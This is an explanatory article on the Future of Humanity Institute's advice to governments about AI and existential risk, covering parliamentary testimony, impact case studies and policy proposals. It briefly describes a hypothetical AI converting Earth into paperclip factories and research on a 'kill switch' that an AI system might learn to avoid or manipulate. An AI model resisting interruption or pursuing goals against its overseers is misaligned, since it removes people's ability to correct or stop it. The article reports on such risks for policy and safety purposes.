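# The Future of Humanity Institute's advice to governments on AI and existential risk

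## The institute and how it came to advise governments

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford that studied threats to the survival of human civilisation and its possible long-run futures. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 with three years of funding, and directed it until Oxford closed it on 16 April 2024. Its staff included philosophers, mathematicians, computer scientists and economists. They also advised the UK Parliament and government, the United Nations and several private companies, at first on catastrophic risks in general and later often on artificial intelligence and engineered pandemics.

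The concept behind most of this advice is existential risk, Bostrom's term for a risk of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. His best-known example, which the journalist Tom Ough retells in *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), is an AI system told to raise a paperclip factory's output. If the system can improve itself in pursuit of that goal, it eventually turns the Earth, and then a growing region of space, into paperclip factories. A pandemic that killed millions but left the survivors able to rebuild would not be an existential risk. To cover such disasters as well, FHI researchers from about 2020 used the broader term "extreme risk" with the UK government, meaning a high-impact threat with potentially global reach.

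Longtermism is the view that the wellbeing of people in the far future should weigh heavily in decisions made now. Bostrom's 2003 paper on "astronomical waste" shows how much this view can change a calculation. A civilisation that spread through space could support an immense number of good lives. Each century of delay would lose a great many of them, but extinction would lose them all, so someone who simply adds up wellbeing should put safety ahead of speed, as Sandberg (2024) explains in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*. (Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, was one of Bostrom's first recruits and stayed until the institute closed.) A government need not accept longtermism to worry about extinction, since the deaths of everyone now alive would be reason enough, but on the longtermist view the loss would be greater still.

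### Why philosophers went to governments

FHI came to advise governments partly because of how it was funded. James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist, gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, at that time the largest gift in the university's history. A small portion paid for FHI, and the rest supported what became the Oxford Martin School, a group of interdisciplinary institutes. Under its director, Ian Goldin, the School expected each institute to answer the "so what?" question of how its research could change the world. Sandberg recalls that when researchers had an answer, the School would support policy outreach anywhere. FHI had good reason to meet this expectation, since about 60% of its funding between 2005 and 2016 came from the School. The remainder was split evenly between an insurance company and private donors.

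The staff needed little encouragement, though. According to Sandberg, the institute's ethos was that publishing for other academics was never enough, and that researchers with an important finding should take it to whoever could use it, including policymakers.

FHI was already advising governments when its later research supplied arguments for doing so. In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used palaeontological evidence to estimate an upper limit on the rate at which natural hazards would wipe out humanity. The limit was low enough to make a strong case that most of the danger comes from human activity, which governments can fund, license or forbid. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman had also modelled a winner-takes-all race between AI developers. Each team in such a race has an incentive to skimp on precautions, because a careful team may lose to a hasty one.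 Urging individual developers to be careful does little to change that incentive, but a rule that binds all of them might, and a public authority is the obvious body to make one.

### Bostrom's first advisory roles

In its first years FHI had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, its director, who gave most of the early advice himself. In 2009 he advised a joint meeting on biomedical risk held by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, and the International Council of Life Sciences. In 2010 and 2011 he sat on a council on catastrophic risks at the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting. He advised the US State Department's Global Futures Forum in 2010 and gave a keynote address at one of its workshops in 2012. His other clients in these years included the consultancy Booz Allen, the arms manufacturer BAE Systems and the MacArthur Foundation. He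 also helped an investment firm prepare talking points for its chief executive's discussion with the leaders of the G8 countries.

The relationship with Amlin, an insurer, developed furthest. Insurers relied on the same few imperfect mathematical models of catastrophe, and Amlin wanted to know whether an error in a shared model could affect many firms at once and cause a collapse like the financial crisis of 2007-8. Bostrom advised the company in 2010. It then put £900,000 into a joint research project, which ended in 2015 with a scoring system for systemic risk. Sandberg thought the work was useful but not a natural fit for FHI, which later passed it to another Oxford institute.

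Most of this list comes from *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*, an impact case study that the University of Oxford's philosophers submitted to the 2014 Research Excellence Framework, the national assessment that helps decide research funding for UK universities. In an impact case study, a university claims effects of its research outside academia.

In that exercise, expert panels scored each submission, and the results informed the allocation of research money (REF, 2012). Impact counted for 20% of the overall assessment, according to Imperial College London's guide, and the case studies for 80% of the impact component. So 16% of a department's result depended on a few short narratives that it chose and wrote itself. Because the panels looked for "reach and significance", a university had strong reason to present its influence as large in these case studies and to leave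 out cases in which officials heard its advice but did nothing.

Oxford wrote that Bostrom's invitations had led to his work "having a large impact on policy", but the evidence it offered is much weaker than that. The Royal Society published a report of the 2009 meeting, which was circulated at a session of the US Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues, where speakers cited Bostrom several times. The passage Oxford quotes from the session's closing summary calls the day "rich in input" and mentions the value of understanding risk, but records no decision. The World Economic Forum council proposed a transnational mechanism to identify and prevent catastrophic risks, but Oxford does not report that anyone set one up. Oxford's opening summary refers to "government departments and major insurance companies", but the details below it name only one of each.

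The remaining pages mostly cover lectures, interviews and readership figures. The only written testimonial Oxford lists is from an education correspondent at BBC News, not an official or minister, and it supports Oxford's account of a BBC article that 1.2 million people read in a day.

Bostrom may have had an effect that the assessment missed, because ideas reach policy slowly, the assessment counted only effects between January 2008 and July 2013, and officials seldom write down who changed their minds. Still, its authors were looking for policy changes to claim and had a strong incentive to find them. They found invitations, a circulated report and a proposal instead, which suggests that there was little else to find by 2013. The one firm result was the £900,000 that FHI received from Amlin.

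### What different records can show

Case studies, like CVs, institutional web pages and memoirs such as Sandberg's, are advisers' own accounts of their work. These accounts are often the only record of private briefings. They are decent evidence that a meeting took place, because the host could contradict a false claim, but poor evidence of its effects. An adviser rarely sees what officials do after the meeting, and has reasons to think well of it. Sandberg warns readers that his history is neither unbiased nor complete. Oxford submitted another case study on FHI's work to the next assessment, in 2021, and the same incentives applied.

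Parliamentary transcripts are a far more reliable record of what an adviser said. Select committees, which are groups of members of the House of Commons or House of Lords, take oral and written evidence and normally publish both, so readers can check the exact words, the date and the questions. If the committee's report quotes a witness, readers can also see which point the members took up. Readers usually can't trace the advice any further, because the government need not accept a committee's recommendations.

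Published proposals record the wording and date of a recommendation, so anyone can compare it with later policy. A match does not by itself show that the proposal influenced the policy, because other people may have urged the same thing or civil servants may already have been working on it. The case for influence is much stronger when a government document cites the proposal as its source or adopts an unusual detail that nobody else had suggested.

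Nearly all the evidence of FHI's advice to governments up to 2013 comes from the advisers' own accounts. From 2014 there are also transcripts and published proposals, partly because far more people wanted to hear from FHI's researchers.

### The AI governance team

Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*, about the dangers of AI that far exceeds human ability, brought the institute fame and then donors. Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee in October 2015. Open Philanthropy, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second sum was about ten times what the Martin School had provided in FHI's first six years.

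Some of FHI's growth went into work on AI governance. Its AI research had focused on making advanced systems safe, but a technical solution helps only if the people building and deploying the systems use it, which depends on competition, law and international politics. In 2017 Allan Dafoe, a scholar of international politics who had taught at Yale, set up a Governance of AI Program at FHI to study these factors. It became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in 2018 and grew into FHI's largest team.

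Advising was part of its purpose from the start. While still at Oxford, the Center for the Governance of AI's team wrote in *About us* that it "actively advises governments and industry leaders on AI strategy". It cited talks at events involving the US Congress, the House of Lords, Germany's foreign ministry, the European Commission and the European Parliament. A talk at an event "involving" Congress could range from a formal hearing to a panel with some congressional staff in the audience.

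A staff member gave a more modest description in 2021, in the discussion beneath *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, which announced that the team was leaving Oxford. The staff member wrote that most of the team's work to date had been "fairly foundational", and that more of the research had begun to offer policymakers concrete advice only in the past year or two. The policy papers had seldom taken a view on whether there should be more or less regulation. This account is easier to believe than the first, because the staff member was writing for supporters and had little to gain from playing down the team's influence.

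Accounts of why GovAI left Oxford also differ slightly. According to the announcement, DeepMind, the AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, had offered Dafoe a senior post. Oxford would not allow him a dual appointment, which GovAI needed to remain an Oxford centre. Sandberg writes that the team left to escape bureaucratic restrictions. The two accounts are fairly compatible, because the announcement also mentions that GovAI's leaders had already considered a nonprofit for its lower administrative overhead.

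The move raised a concern about conflicts of interest for a group that advised on regulation. One reader of the announcement asked how GovAI could study the control of AI companies while an employee of one of them helped to lead it. The staff member answered that people with a clear conflict of interest would recuse themselves, and that no single sector would hold a majority on the board. Dafoe is now Google DeepMind's director of frontier safety and governance. Any advice GovAI has given governments since 2021 is its own rather than FHI's.

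### The Precipice, the freeze and the closure

FHI was at its largest just before the COVID-19 pandemic, with about 40 staff as well as interns and visitors. In March 2020 Toby Ord, one of its senior researchers, published *The Precipice*. Ord had trained in computer science before turning to philosophy, and had helped to found effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. Sandberg calls the book the first full-length treatment of existential risk for a wide audience. It covered climate change, AI and man-made pandemics, and appeared within weeks of the first British lockdown. Along with Bostrom, Ord became one of the institute's two most visible advisers to governments.

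The pandemic made officials more willing to think about rare disasters, and in 2021 FHI researchers co-wrote *Future Proof*, a report on the UK's preparedness for extreme risks. By then the institute was shrinking. In 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which FHI formally belonged, had stopped it from hiring or raising funds. Lead researchers left, junior researchers could not find a way to stay, and a large part of the £13.3 million went unspent.

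FHI had also lost policy work to administrative problems other than the freeze. FHI researcher Jan Kulveit led a COVID-19 forecasting project during the first wave and wanted to extend it to medium-range forecasts for the whole world, which could have warned of a second wave. A philanthropic funder offered the money. Ough reports that the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened.

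FHI's members mostly blame the faculty for what followed. Bostrom called it "death by bureaucracy" in a statement that the Oxford Times reprinted, and pointed out that most of his researchers by then were not philosophers. Ough's reporting lays some of the blame on FHI itself. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior staff member, wrote that being uncooperative constantly did FHI serious harm. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 in a letter criticising Bostrom for putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg concedes that the institute put too little effort into university politics.

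In January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for a racist email he had sent to a mailing list in 1996, along with the email itself. Oxford suspended him while it investigated, and told him that August that it did not consider him a racist. Late in 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Bostrom says the university told him that it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI and that the email had played no part. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* prints Oxford's public statement in full. The statement says only that the university regularly reviews how it organises research. Nobody on either side has suggested that FHI's advice to governments had anything to do with its closure.

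## Testimony to the UK Parliament, 2014 to 2023

Bostrom appeared before a House of Lords committee on digital skills in July 2014. The Commons Science and Technology Committee began an inquiry into AI in March 2016, after it had asked the government for a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy and the government could not produce one. The committee took 67 written submissions and heard 12 witnesses, including Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a research fellow at FHI.

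### Cotton-Barratt and the Commons inquiry, 2016

Cotton-Barratt spoke on 24 May 2016, after a panel of engineers and computer scientists. One of them, Nick Jennings of the Royal Society's working group on machine learning, had told the members that general AI was "an extremely long way away". Cotton-Barratt was less sure and cited surveys of AI researchers, according to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016). He said the average expert gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10% chance of arriving in the 2020s. He granted that people who choose to work on AI may be optimistic about it, but thought they still knew the technology better than outsiders.

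He therefore advised legislators not to try to settle the long-term questions yet. But because rules tend to stay in place once made, he said, those written for the systems of the next few years should still make sense if the systems become radically more capable. He suggested that machines might take small decisions alone but should consult a human before important ones. He also thought it might be natural to stop short of letting machines decide to kill, even if allowing it looked beneficial in the short term, though he said he wasn't sure.

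Cotton-Barratt turned to FHI's distinctive concerns when Graham Stringer MP asked how anyone could verify that a machine that learns and plans is still doing what its makers intended. He said this needed far more research. The chair, Nicola Blackwood, asked whether it was too early for such work. Cotton-Barratt replied that it would be for most technologies, because safety research gets easier once engineers have a working machine to study, but that AI's effects could be so extreme that it seemed worth starting early. He ended by saying that reasonable people disagreed about whether making machines act in line with human interests would be easy or hard, and that the government should not assume it would be easy. He wanted the government to fund academic research on the question, or perhaps study it internally.

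FHI's written evidence asked for more than Cotton-Barratt did in person. The Oxford Martin School (2016) summarised it as a call for regulatory bodies in both industry and government, and for a standing body of AI researchers, social scientists, ethicists, industry representatives and ministries. A joint submission from FHI, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and two other groups proposed a commission like Baroness Warnock's, which examined the ethics of IVF in the early 1980s. Cotton-Barratt was lukewarm when Matt Warman MP asked him whether AI needed its own ethics council. The government was already planning a council on the ethics of data science, and he thought that might be the right level for now and that Parliament could revisit the question in a few years.

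### Oxford's claim to the AI commission

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published its report, *Robotics and artificial intelligence*, in October 2016. The members thought it too soon for sector-wide rules. They recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence, based at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. The commission would establish principles for developing and applying AI, and advise the government on any regulation needed to limit AI's progress.

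The University of Oxford claimed some of the credit for the commission in *AI*, the impact case study on FHI that it submitted for the 2021 assessment. *AI* lists the commission under "Changed policy regarding future of AI" and states that Cotton-Barratt's testimony "informed" the recommendation. It wrongly dates the testimony to 24 March 2016, when the inquiry was two days old. The committee's transcript and the UK Parliament's *Oral evidence transcript* (2016) both give 24 May.

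The report supports the claim fairly well. Oxford points to four passages, and FHI appears in three of them. In paragraph 59 the members note that witnesses wanted attention to the ethical and legal questions now, and cite Cotton-Barratt and a network of robotics researchers in a footnote. In paragraph 65 they quote Cotton-Barratt on Britain's "intellectual leadership", give FHI as an example, and describe the joint proposal for a Warnock-style commission. Paragraph 66 includes his list of the people who should take part. Paragraph 73 contains the recommendation and doesn't cite anyone.

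But others had asked for much the same thing. The innovation foundation Nesta published its case for a "Machine Intelligence Commission" in February 2016, before the inquiry opened, and the committee cites it directly after FHI's proposal. The campaign group Future Advocacy also suggested the Warnock model in writing, and Jennings had praised that model in oral evidence on the day Cotton-Barratt spoke. The committee also did not adopt any unusual detail of FHI's version. FHI wanted ministries on the standing body, but the committee's list of members included lawyers, philosophers, industry, charities and the public, and no ministries.

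"Informed" is therefore a fair word, since the members credited FHI by name as one of several sources. But Oxford cites the wrong evidence. The written submissions argued for a commission, while a witness in the session Oxford cites said that a separate AI council could probably wait.

FHI's research also reached the committee through a BBC News story. In their discussion of safety, the members describe work by Google DeepMind and Oxford academics on a "kill switch", which would let human overseers repeatedly interrupt an AI system without the system learning to avoid or manipulate the interruptions. This matches a 2016 paper that FHI's Stuart Armstrong wrote with a DeepMind researcher.

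### Bostrom before the Lords, 2017

On 19 July 2017 Bostrom spoke at a joint meeting of two all-party parliamentary groups, which are informal associations of MPs and peers. The astronomer Martin Rees chaired the meeting, which addressed the question "How do we make AI safe for humans?", according to the APPG for Future Generations' *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks*. The AI researcher Joanna Bryson, who also spoke, wrote that she would have corrected two things in Bostrom's talk if she had spoken after him (Bryson 2018).

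That October the Lords' own inquiry held its first public session, with three professors: Bostrom, Wendy Hall of Southampton, who was co-chairing a review of AI for the government, and Michael Wooldridge, head of computer science at Oxford. The transcript is in the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume*. The chairman, Lord Clement-Jones, began by asking for the biggest opportunities and risks of the coming decade. Bostrom started with basic research and what it might reveal about the human brain, then turned to search engines, advertising and self-driving cars. He went on to surveillance, including facial recognition in China, and possibly autonomous weapons. He presented these as important applications more than as dangers, but Hall remarked that most of his examples were "pretty negative".

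Bostrom did not mention human extinction in his answer. The ten-year horizon largely explains this, since few experts expected human-level AI so soon. He had a better chance to raise it a few minutes later. Wooldridge had told the committee that there had been no substantial progress towards general AI, and Lord Giddens doubted that a machine could ever grasp meaning. The chairman invited Bostrom to treat the session as a seminar. Bostrom explained that older programs could reason with a symbol for "apple" but could not recognise an apple, while newer ones learn what an apple looks like from pictures and can connect that to a robot's movements. This was a good reply to Giddens, but Bostrom did not go on to explain why further progress might be dangerous, which was the subject of *Superintelligence*.

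On other subjects Bostrom gave sensible, fairly conventional advice. He expected offshoring and online retail to affect jobs at least as much as AI over ten years, so he preferred a general labour market policy to one aimed at AI. Baroness Grender worried that the National Health Service might be selling its patient data too cheaply. He pointed out that China had just put between one and two million health records online for free, so data that a company needs only once, to train an algorithm, could soon lose its value. A company that wanted to keep advising British patients would need continuing access to their records, which would give the NHS something to bargain with.

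Viscount Ridley asked whether the government was doing enough to seize the opportunities of AI and reduce its risks. Bostrom addressed the opportunities, saying that Canada had launched a C$125 million national AI strategy and, within a month, added C$170 million for the Vector Institute, partly from industry. He said that senior academics could earn half a million dollars a year at a technology company, so universities needed to do more than usual to keep them. He warned that, DeepMind aside, Britain risked losing its lead unless it made AI a national priority, as other governments had.

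This advice is in tension with FHI's own research. Bostrom had helped build the model in which racing developers skimp on precautions, yet he described a race between countries and advised Britain to keep up. In his defence, funding universities is different from funding a company in a hurry, and a country with a strong AI sector may have more influence over how others behave. He made neither argument to the Lords.

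As in 2016, the institute was bolder in writing than in oral evidence. *Artificial Intelligence?*, a commentary on the Lords' report by the think tank The Entrepreneurs Network, noted that Bostrom had not gone into the risks as a witness but that FHI's written evidence was explicit about long-term AI safety. FHI had also offered to help with policy on the subject. The think tank urged the Lords to accept, which suggests that they had not yet done so.

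### PhD places and grant conditions

Oxford's case study connects FHI with two recommendations in the Lords committee's 2018 report. The committee wanted more funding for PhD places in AI and machine learning, and it wanted universities and research councils to insist that applicants for AI grants show awareness of how others might misuse their work. Oxford writes that both recommendations came "following" Bostrom's testimony and FHI's written evidence, which gives the order of events but doesn't establish that FHI influenced the committee.

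In the transcript, most of the argument for more PhDs comes from Wooldridge, of Oxford's computer science department, rather than from Bostrom. Wooldridge told the Lords that nearly everyone at DeepMind had a doctorate and that "we need more PhDs with the right kinds of skills". He said the shortage was so severe that an Oxford doctoral student in machine learning could reasonably expect to be a millionaire within a few years. Hall agreed that Britain should "go aggressively for PhDs and masters", and her government review, then about to appear, also dealt with skills. Bostrom's remarks about Canada support public spending on university AI in general, but he was worried about keeping senior academics.

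The recommendation about misuse is closer to FHI's interests. In 2017 its researchers took part in a workshop on malicious uses of AI, which led to a report with many co-authors the following year. In November 2017, seven weeks after Bostrom's session, one of the members, Lord Swinfen, asked two cybersecurity specialists whether AI researchers needed to be more aware of how others might misuse their research. The members may have got the idea from FHI, but they may also have got it from the many other witnesses they heard that autumn.

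Oxford's remaining parliamentary example involves Allan Dafoe, who led FHI's governance team. In October 2017 the all-party group on AI recommended that the UK study other countries' practices and look at AI through "both a national and international lens". By Oxford's account, the group made both recommendations after quoting Dafoe's remark that AI is an issue in both domains. This direct citation is better evidence of influence than the order of events alone, but the advice is so general that hardly anyone would have opposed it.

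Oxford classes all of this as changed policy, but every item is a recommendation from parliamentarians to somebody else. The 2021 case study reports no decision by a minister or department that followed from any of them. Oxford's earlier case study has the same weakness, though the 2021 version at least cites published reports that a reader can check for FHI's name.

### Bostrom before the Foreign Affairs Committee, 2023

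Bostrom was much more direct when the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee questioned him on 24 October 2023, six years after the Lords session and a week before the UK hosted an international summit on AI safety. Bob Seely MP mentioned *The Terminator* and asked whether humanity had a future with AI. According to the committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), Bostrom replied that increasingly powerful general AI would pose significant risks, "including some existential risks to the survival of the human species".

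Bostrom described several ways AI could go wrong. Engineers might fail to make a system do what its operators intended. If they succeeded, the operators might still use it for terrible ends, as others had used earlier technologies to wage war. And many systems serving different users might together unsettle a society in ways nobody had planned, as he thought the printing press had. Seely raised the danger of handing nuclear weapons to a computer. Bostrom agreed that it would be very dangerous, but did not think most of the risk lay there, because the danger was obvious enough to make policymakers reluctant to do it.

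The difference from 2017 probably has more to do with the questions and the political climate than with any change in his views. Seely had asked about the fate of humanity, whereas Clement-Jones had asked about the next ten years. Existential risk had also become a respectable subject in Westminster by 2023, and another witness complained that recent discussions had focused on it too much.

In 2017 Bostrom listed surveillance among the uses of AI to expect within ten years. In the later session he said that existing technology was already "quite up to the task" for anyone with access to people's messages. He said a dictator could use it to find pockets of resistance early, and a political campaign could write a different message for every voter. The campaign's main limits would be a shortage of data and the fear that a few of its millions of emails would embarrass the candidate.

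His recommendations to governments changed the most. He proposed that developers test the next generation of large language models before releasing them widely, to show that the models would resist attempts to use them for making biological weapons or committing cybercrime, or that other safeguards were in place. When many companies compete to develop AI, he said, the whole regime is only as strong as the least scrupulous of them, so policymakers should set standards that "prop up the bottom".

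He applied the same reasoning to countries. In most areas he was content for national rules to differ, because a single global standard might be misconceived and nobody would have an alternative to compare it with. But he wanted minimum international standards where one country's mistake could harm everyone. He thought China might accept them because, like Britain, it did not want the ability to make weapons of mass destruction to spread. He also wanted governments to commit early to the principle that AI should be "for the benefit of all humanity", even if it had no regulatory force at first.

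These policies were more concrete than anything FHI's witnesses had offered in person in 2016 or 2017, but they were still only outlines. Bostrom did not say who would run the tests, what would count as passing, or what would happen to a company that released a model anyway. When Henry Smith MP asked for his comments on technical standards, he had none. He defended the lack of detail by saying that AI would be "a different beast one year from now", so a 200-page plan for governing it worldwide would not last. That is a good reason not to write such a long plan, but it does less to justify leaving open who would run the tests.

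### The objection about present harms

Pia Hüsch, who researched technology and national security at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, objected to the emphasis on existential risk. She said she appreciated the concern, but big technology companies had done much to foster it, and it risked distracting from harms already happening, such as biased decisions, discrimination, breaches of privacy, data theft, disinformation and manipulation. She said regulators could already deal with these under existing rules such as data protection law. Later she found "a certain irony" in taking advice about voluntary standards from companies that governments had failed to regulate in the past.

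Bostrom did not answer her directly, but parts of his evidence could serve as a reply. He had discussed mass surveillance and the manipulation of voters at some length before she spoke, so the session had not neglected present dangers in favour of extinction. The tests he proposed would also detect harms far less severe than extinction, such as help with cybercrime. Her remedy, data protection law, was not written to stop a chatbot from helping someone make a pathogen, so it would not cover the case that worried him most.

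Her suspicion of the companies is harder to assess. Bostrom said the AI laboratories were themselves keen on testing before release, which she could have taken as support for her point. But a minimum standard for every developer is much stricter than the voluntary commitments she was criticising, and his remark about the least scrupulous developer is an argument against relying on goodwill.

Bostrom did not answer Hüsch's point about attention. Officials have limited time, as Hüsch reminded the members when she argued for strengthening existing international bodies before creating new ones. Bostrom gave no guidance on how ministers should divide their effort between an unfair algorithm in use today and a catastrophe that may never come. Longtermism offers an answer, but he did not present it to the committee. The two witnesses otherwise held similar views on policy. Hüsch called international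 cooperation on AI "pivotal", although she expected no treaty soon, and she wanted Britain to keep pressing for international technical standards.

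## Published proposals to the UK government, from 2014 to Future Proof

FHI's researchers could choose the subjects of their published proposals, whereas committee witnesses answer members' questions. The proposals became much more specific over time, and by 2021 the researchers were even suggesting job titles and salaries.

### Two papers from 2014

In September 2014 Bostrom, Toby Ord, Owen Cotton-Barratt and four colleagues published *Unprecedented Technological Risks*, a Future of Humanity Institute policy brief on synthetic biology, geoengineering, distributed manufacturing (of which 3D printing is an early form) and AI. Its most useful part explains why markets and politics neglect such risks. Protection from a global catastrophe is a public good that benefits everyone, so even a large country recovers only a small part of what it spends. Safety rules impose costs on a few industries,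 which therefore have good reason to lobby against them, while the benefits are spread thinly across everyone and are hard to see when the rules work. Governments can't learn by trial and error from a disaster that has never happened. Many of the people who would benefit are not yet born, while politicians face an election every few years.

The brief also estimated the expected loss from a technological catastrophe at $200 billion a year. It valued all future output at more than $2,000 trillion, assuming that the world economy never grew and that output counted for 3% less with each year of delay. In an informal poll at a 2008 Oxford conference, participants had put the chance of such a catastrophe within a century above 10%, or about 0.1% a year, and the brief assumed that it would destroy a tenth of civilisation's value. The estimate is a decent argument for spending something, but it depends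 heavily on the poll, and $200 billion is the value of removing the risk altogether, which none of the brief's policies would do.

Those policies included a government-commissioned review of the risks, compulsory insurance for dangerous research, and a rule that companies making DNA to order must screen orders for pathogens. On AI, the authors suggested subsidising safe virtual environments in which developers would test new systems by default.

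Beckstead and Ord's *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (2014) made a similar case in the annual report of the government's chief scientific adviser, Mark Walport, but was more careful about AI than the brief. In a survey that Bostrom had helped to run, the median AI researcher gave an 8% chance that machines able to do most human jobs would prove "extremely bad" for humanity. Beckstead and Ord warned against taking this at face value, since only 29 of the 100 researchers had replied and they were experts in building AI, not in predicting its effects. They also described a 2009 panel of leading researchers who doubted that people would lose control of AI on a large scale. They concluded only that nobody could rule the risk out, so the government should include it in horizon scanning, its systematic search for future threats.

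The chapter in the chief scientific adviser's report gave existential risk some official standing, but it was not government policy, according to a notice at the front of the volume. Neither paper settled who in government should be responsible for these risks. Ord took up that question after the pandemic began.

### Ord's three lines of defence

When COVID-19 arrived, the Civil Contingencies Secretariat in the Cabinet Office was compiling a classified list of dangers called the National Security Risk Assessment and a public version called the National Risk Register. The register had estimated that a new infectious disease might cause up to 100 deaths. Each danger had a lead department that planned for it. According to the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), nobody formally audited the departments' plans, and the secretariat could not compel departments to work together.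 Its director described its approach as "carrot rather than stick".

Ord (2021) borrowed the model in *Proposal for a New ‘Three Lines of Defence’ Approach to UK Risk* from finance and other industries. The three lines are the people who own a risk, those who oversee how the owners manage it, and those who audit both groups.

Departments would remain the first line of defence. They handled ordinary risks fairly well but often neglected extreme ones, so Ord proposed eight Risk Ownership Units of two to six civil servants each. Separate units would cover AI, biological security, extreme climate change, defence and cybersecurity, the electricity grid, research, the government's own risk processes, and international work. Each unit would belong fully to its department, and ministers would stay accountable for the risks.

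A Chief Risk Officer with an office of 11 people would form the second line. Under the existing system, no single official answered for the whole range of risks, so urgent business kept drawing attention away from unlikely disasters. The Chief Risk Officer could assign a risk to a minister, check the department's plan and hold the minister to account for it. The office would also assess how well existing safeguards would hold and how fast the damage would spread, which together make up vulnerability, whereas the 2021 system relied mainly on likelihood and impact.

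The third line would be a National Extreme Risks Institute with 13 staff, outside government and legally independent of it. It would audit the government's work to correct for officials' habit of checking their own assumptions and preparing for the last disaster. It would send recommendations to the Chief Risk Officer, whose job would include carrying them out.

Suppose AI systems became good at finding security flaws in the electricity grid's software. The AI Risk Unit, three officials in the business department, would be following AI progress and should notice early. It would alert the grid unit and help to draft a plan, perhaps to search the software with the same AI tools before an attacker did. If the business and defence departments each thought the other was responsible, the Chief Risk Officer would assign the problem to one minister. An AI specialist in the Chief Risk Officer's office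 would check the plan and press for changes if the grid's safeguards looked weak. The institute's AI expert would then look for what everyone else had missed, such as a foreign supplier whose software no department had tested.

Only five people in the proposed structure would work mainly on AI, although Ord budgeted separately for more experts across government. None of them could give orders to AI companies.

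A bigger difficulty is the Chief Risk Officer's authority. Sir Oliver Letwin, a former Cabinet minister, told the Lords that even a minister for resilience would lack the rank to make the Prime Minister and the Chancellor spend money on "something that is not happening". An official on Ord's suggested salary of £120,000 would surely find it harder. Ord wanted the officer to have strong political backing, but a government willing to give it would already have solved much of the problem. He also wanted the head of the institute to chair a committee to which the Chief Risk Officer reported. The head would then help to supervise the officer whom the institute audited, which would weaken the independence the institute was supposed to provide.

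Ord put the annual cost at £8.26 million, about half for staff and half for the first reforms. He justified this partly with his estimate from *The Precipice* of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe in the next 100 years. Unaligned AI contributes most to that estimate, at one in ten. These figures are personal judgements, and he told the Lords that other experts would differ. The case for the proposal hardly depends on them, though, since a far smaller risk would justify spending £8 million a year if the new structure reduced it appreciably.

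*Three lines of defence*, the version that Ord submitted to the Lords, gave the oversight job to a Deputy National Security Adviser instead of a Chief Risk Officer. Ord also added that philanthropists might contribute around £5 million and that about 20 experts were interested in leading or working in the new bodies. The offer made the plan cheaper and easier to staff, but it also meant that people from Ord's own field might pay for and run the institute that told ministers how much attention the field deserved.

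### Future Proof

In June 2021, *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021) combined the three lines with a much longer list of reforms for the government to make within 12 months. Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther ran the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), an independent London think tank. Mercer had worked in the international development department and Dannreuther in the Cabinet Office. Both were also affiliates of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

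FHI researchers wrote only part of the report. Three of them, Cassidy Nelson, Gregory Lewis and Piers Millett, contributed the biosecurity section. The AI section came from Jess Whittlestone at Cambridge, Jade Leung at OpenAI, and Markus Anderljung of GovAI, which was then part of FHI. Cambridge affiliates contributed the sections on risk management and research funding.

Future Proof presented the end of the pandemic as an opportunity for reform like the one in 1945, after which Britain founded the National Health Service. COVID-19 had cost more than £300 billion in 2020 alone, so voters and ministers could see the cost of poor preparation. The report warned that this "social immune response" would fade and urged the government to create lasting institutions before it did. Upcoming government plans were another reason to act quickly. In March 2021 the Integrated Review of security and foreign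 policy had promised a national resilience strategy, and an AI strategy, a biosecurity review and a spending review were due to follow. Future Proof called for these to cover engineered pandemics and AI as well as another natural outbreak.

They made five recommendations on AI:

1. Improve foresight and the tracking of progress in AI research (£600,000 a year).
2. Bring more technical AI expertise into government through an equivalent of TechCongress, an American scheme that places technologists in Congress (£1.5 million a year).
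3. Keep AI systems out of nuclear command, control and communications, and lead efforts to make this an international norm.
4. Set up stress-testing of the safety and security of computer and AI systems throughout their lifetime (£200,000 a year).
5. Update the Ministry of Defence's definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems.

The nuclear recommendation went beyond having a human make the final decision, by also excluding AI from the systems that inform and transmit that decision. Ord and colleagues thought automation would raise the chance of an accidental launch without bringing proportionate benefits. They also objected that Britain's definition of autonomous weapons covered only systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction". No weapon in development could do that, so Britain was discussing rules for machines that did not exist, while other governments were discussing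 weapons that might exist soon.

None of the five recommendations would have required an AI company to do anything, which is surprising because FHI's own model of an AI race is an argument for binding rules. Future Proof went further on biotechnology, calling for all DNA orders to be screened for dangerous pathogens, with regulation if companies did not achieve this voluntarily. In 2021 there was no equally obvious AI product to inspect, and the authors may have judged that ministers would accept better monitoring sooner than regulation. As a result, the most detailed advice FHI had helped to write contained no precedent for Bostrom's 2023 proposal of tests before release.

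The other biosecurity proposals were a single body responsible for all biological threats (£1 million a year), a Biosecurity Leadership Council with a liaison officer to link scientists and the security services (£1 million a year), and a £3 million prize for clinical metagenomics. This technique reads all the genetic material in a patient's sample and compares it with known pathogens, so it could identify a new virus in the first few patients.

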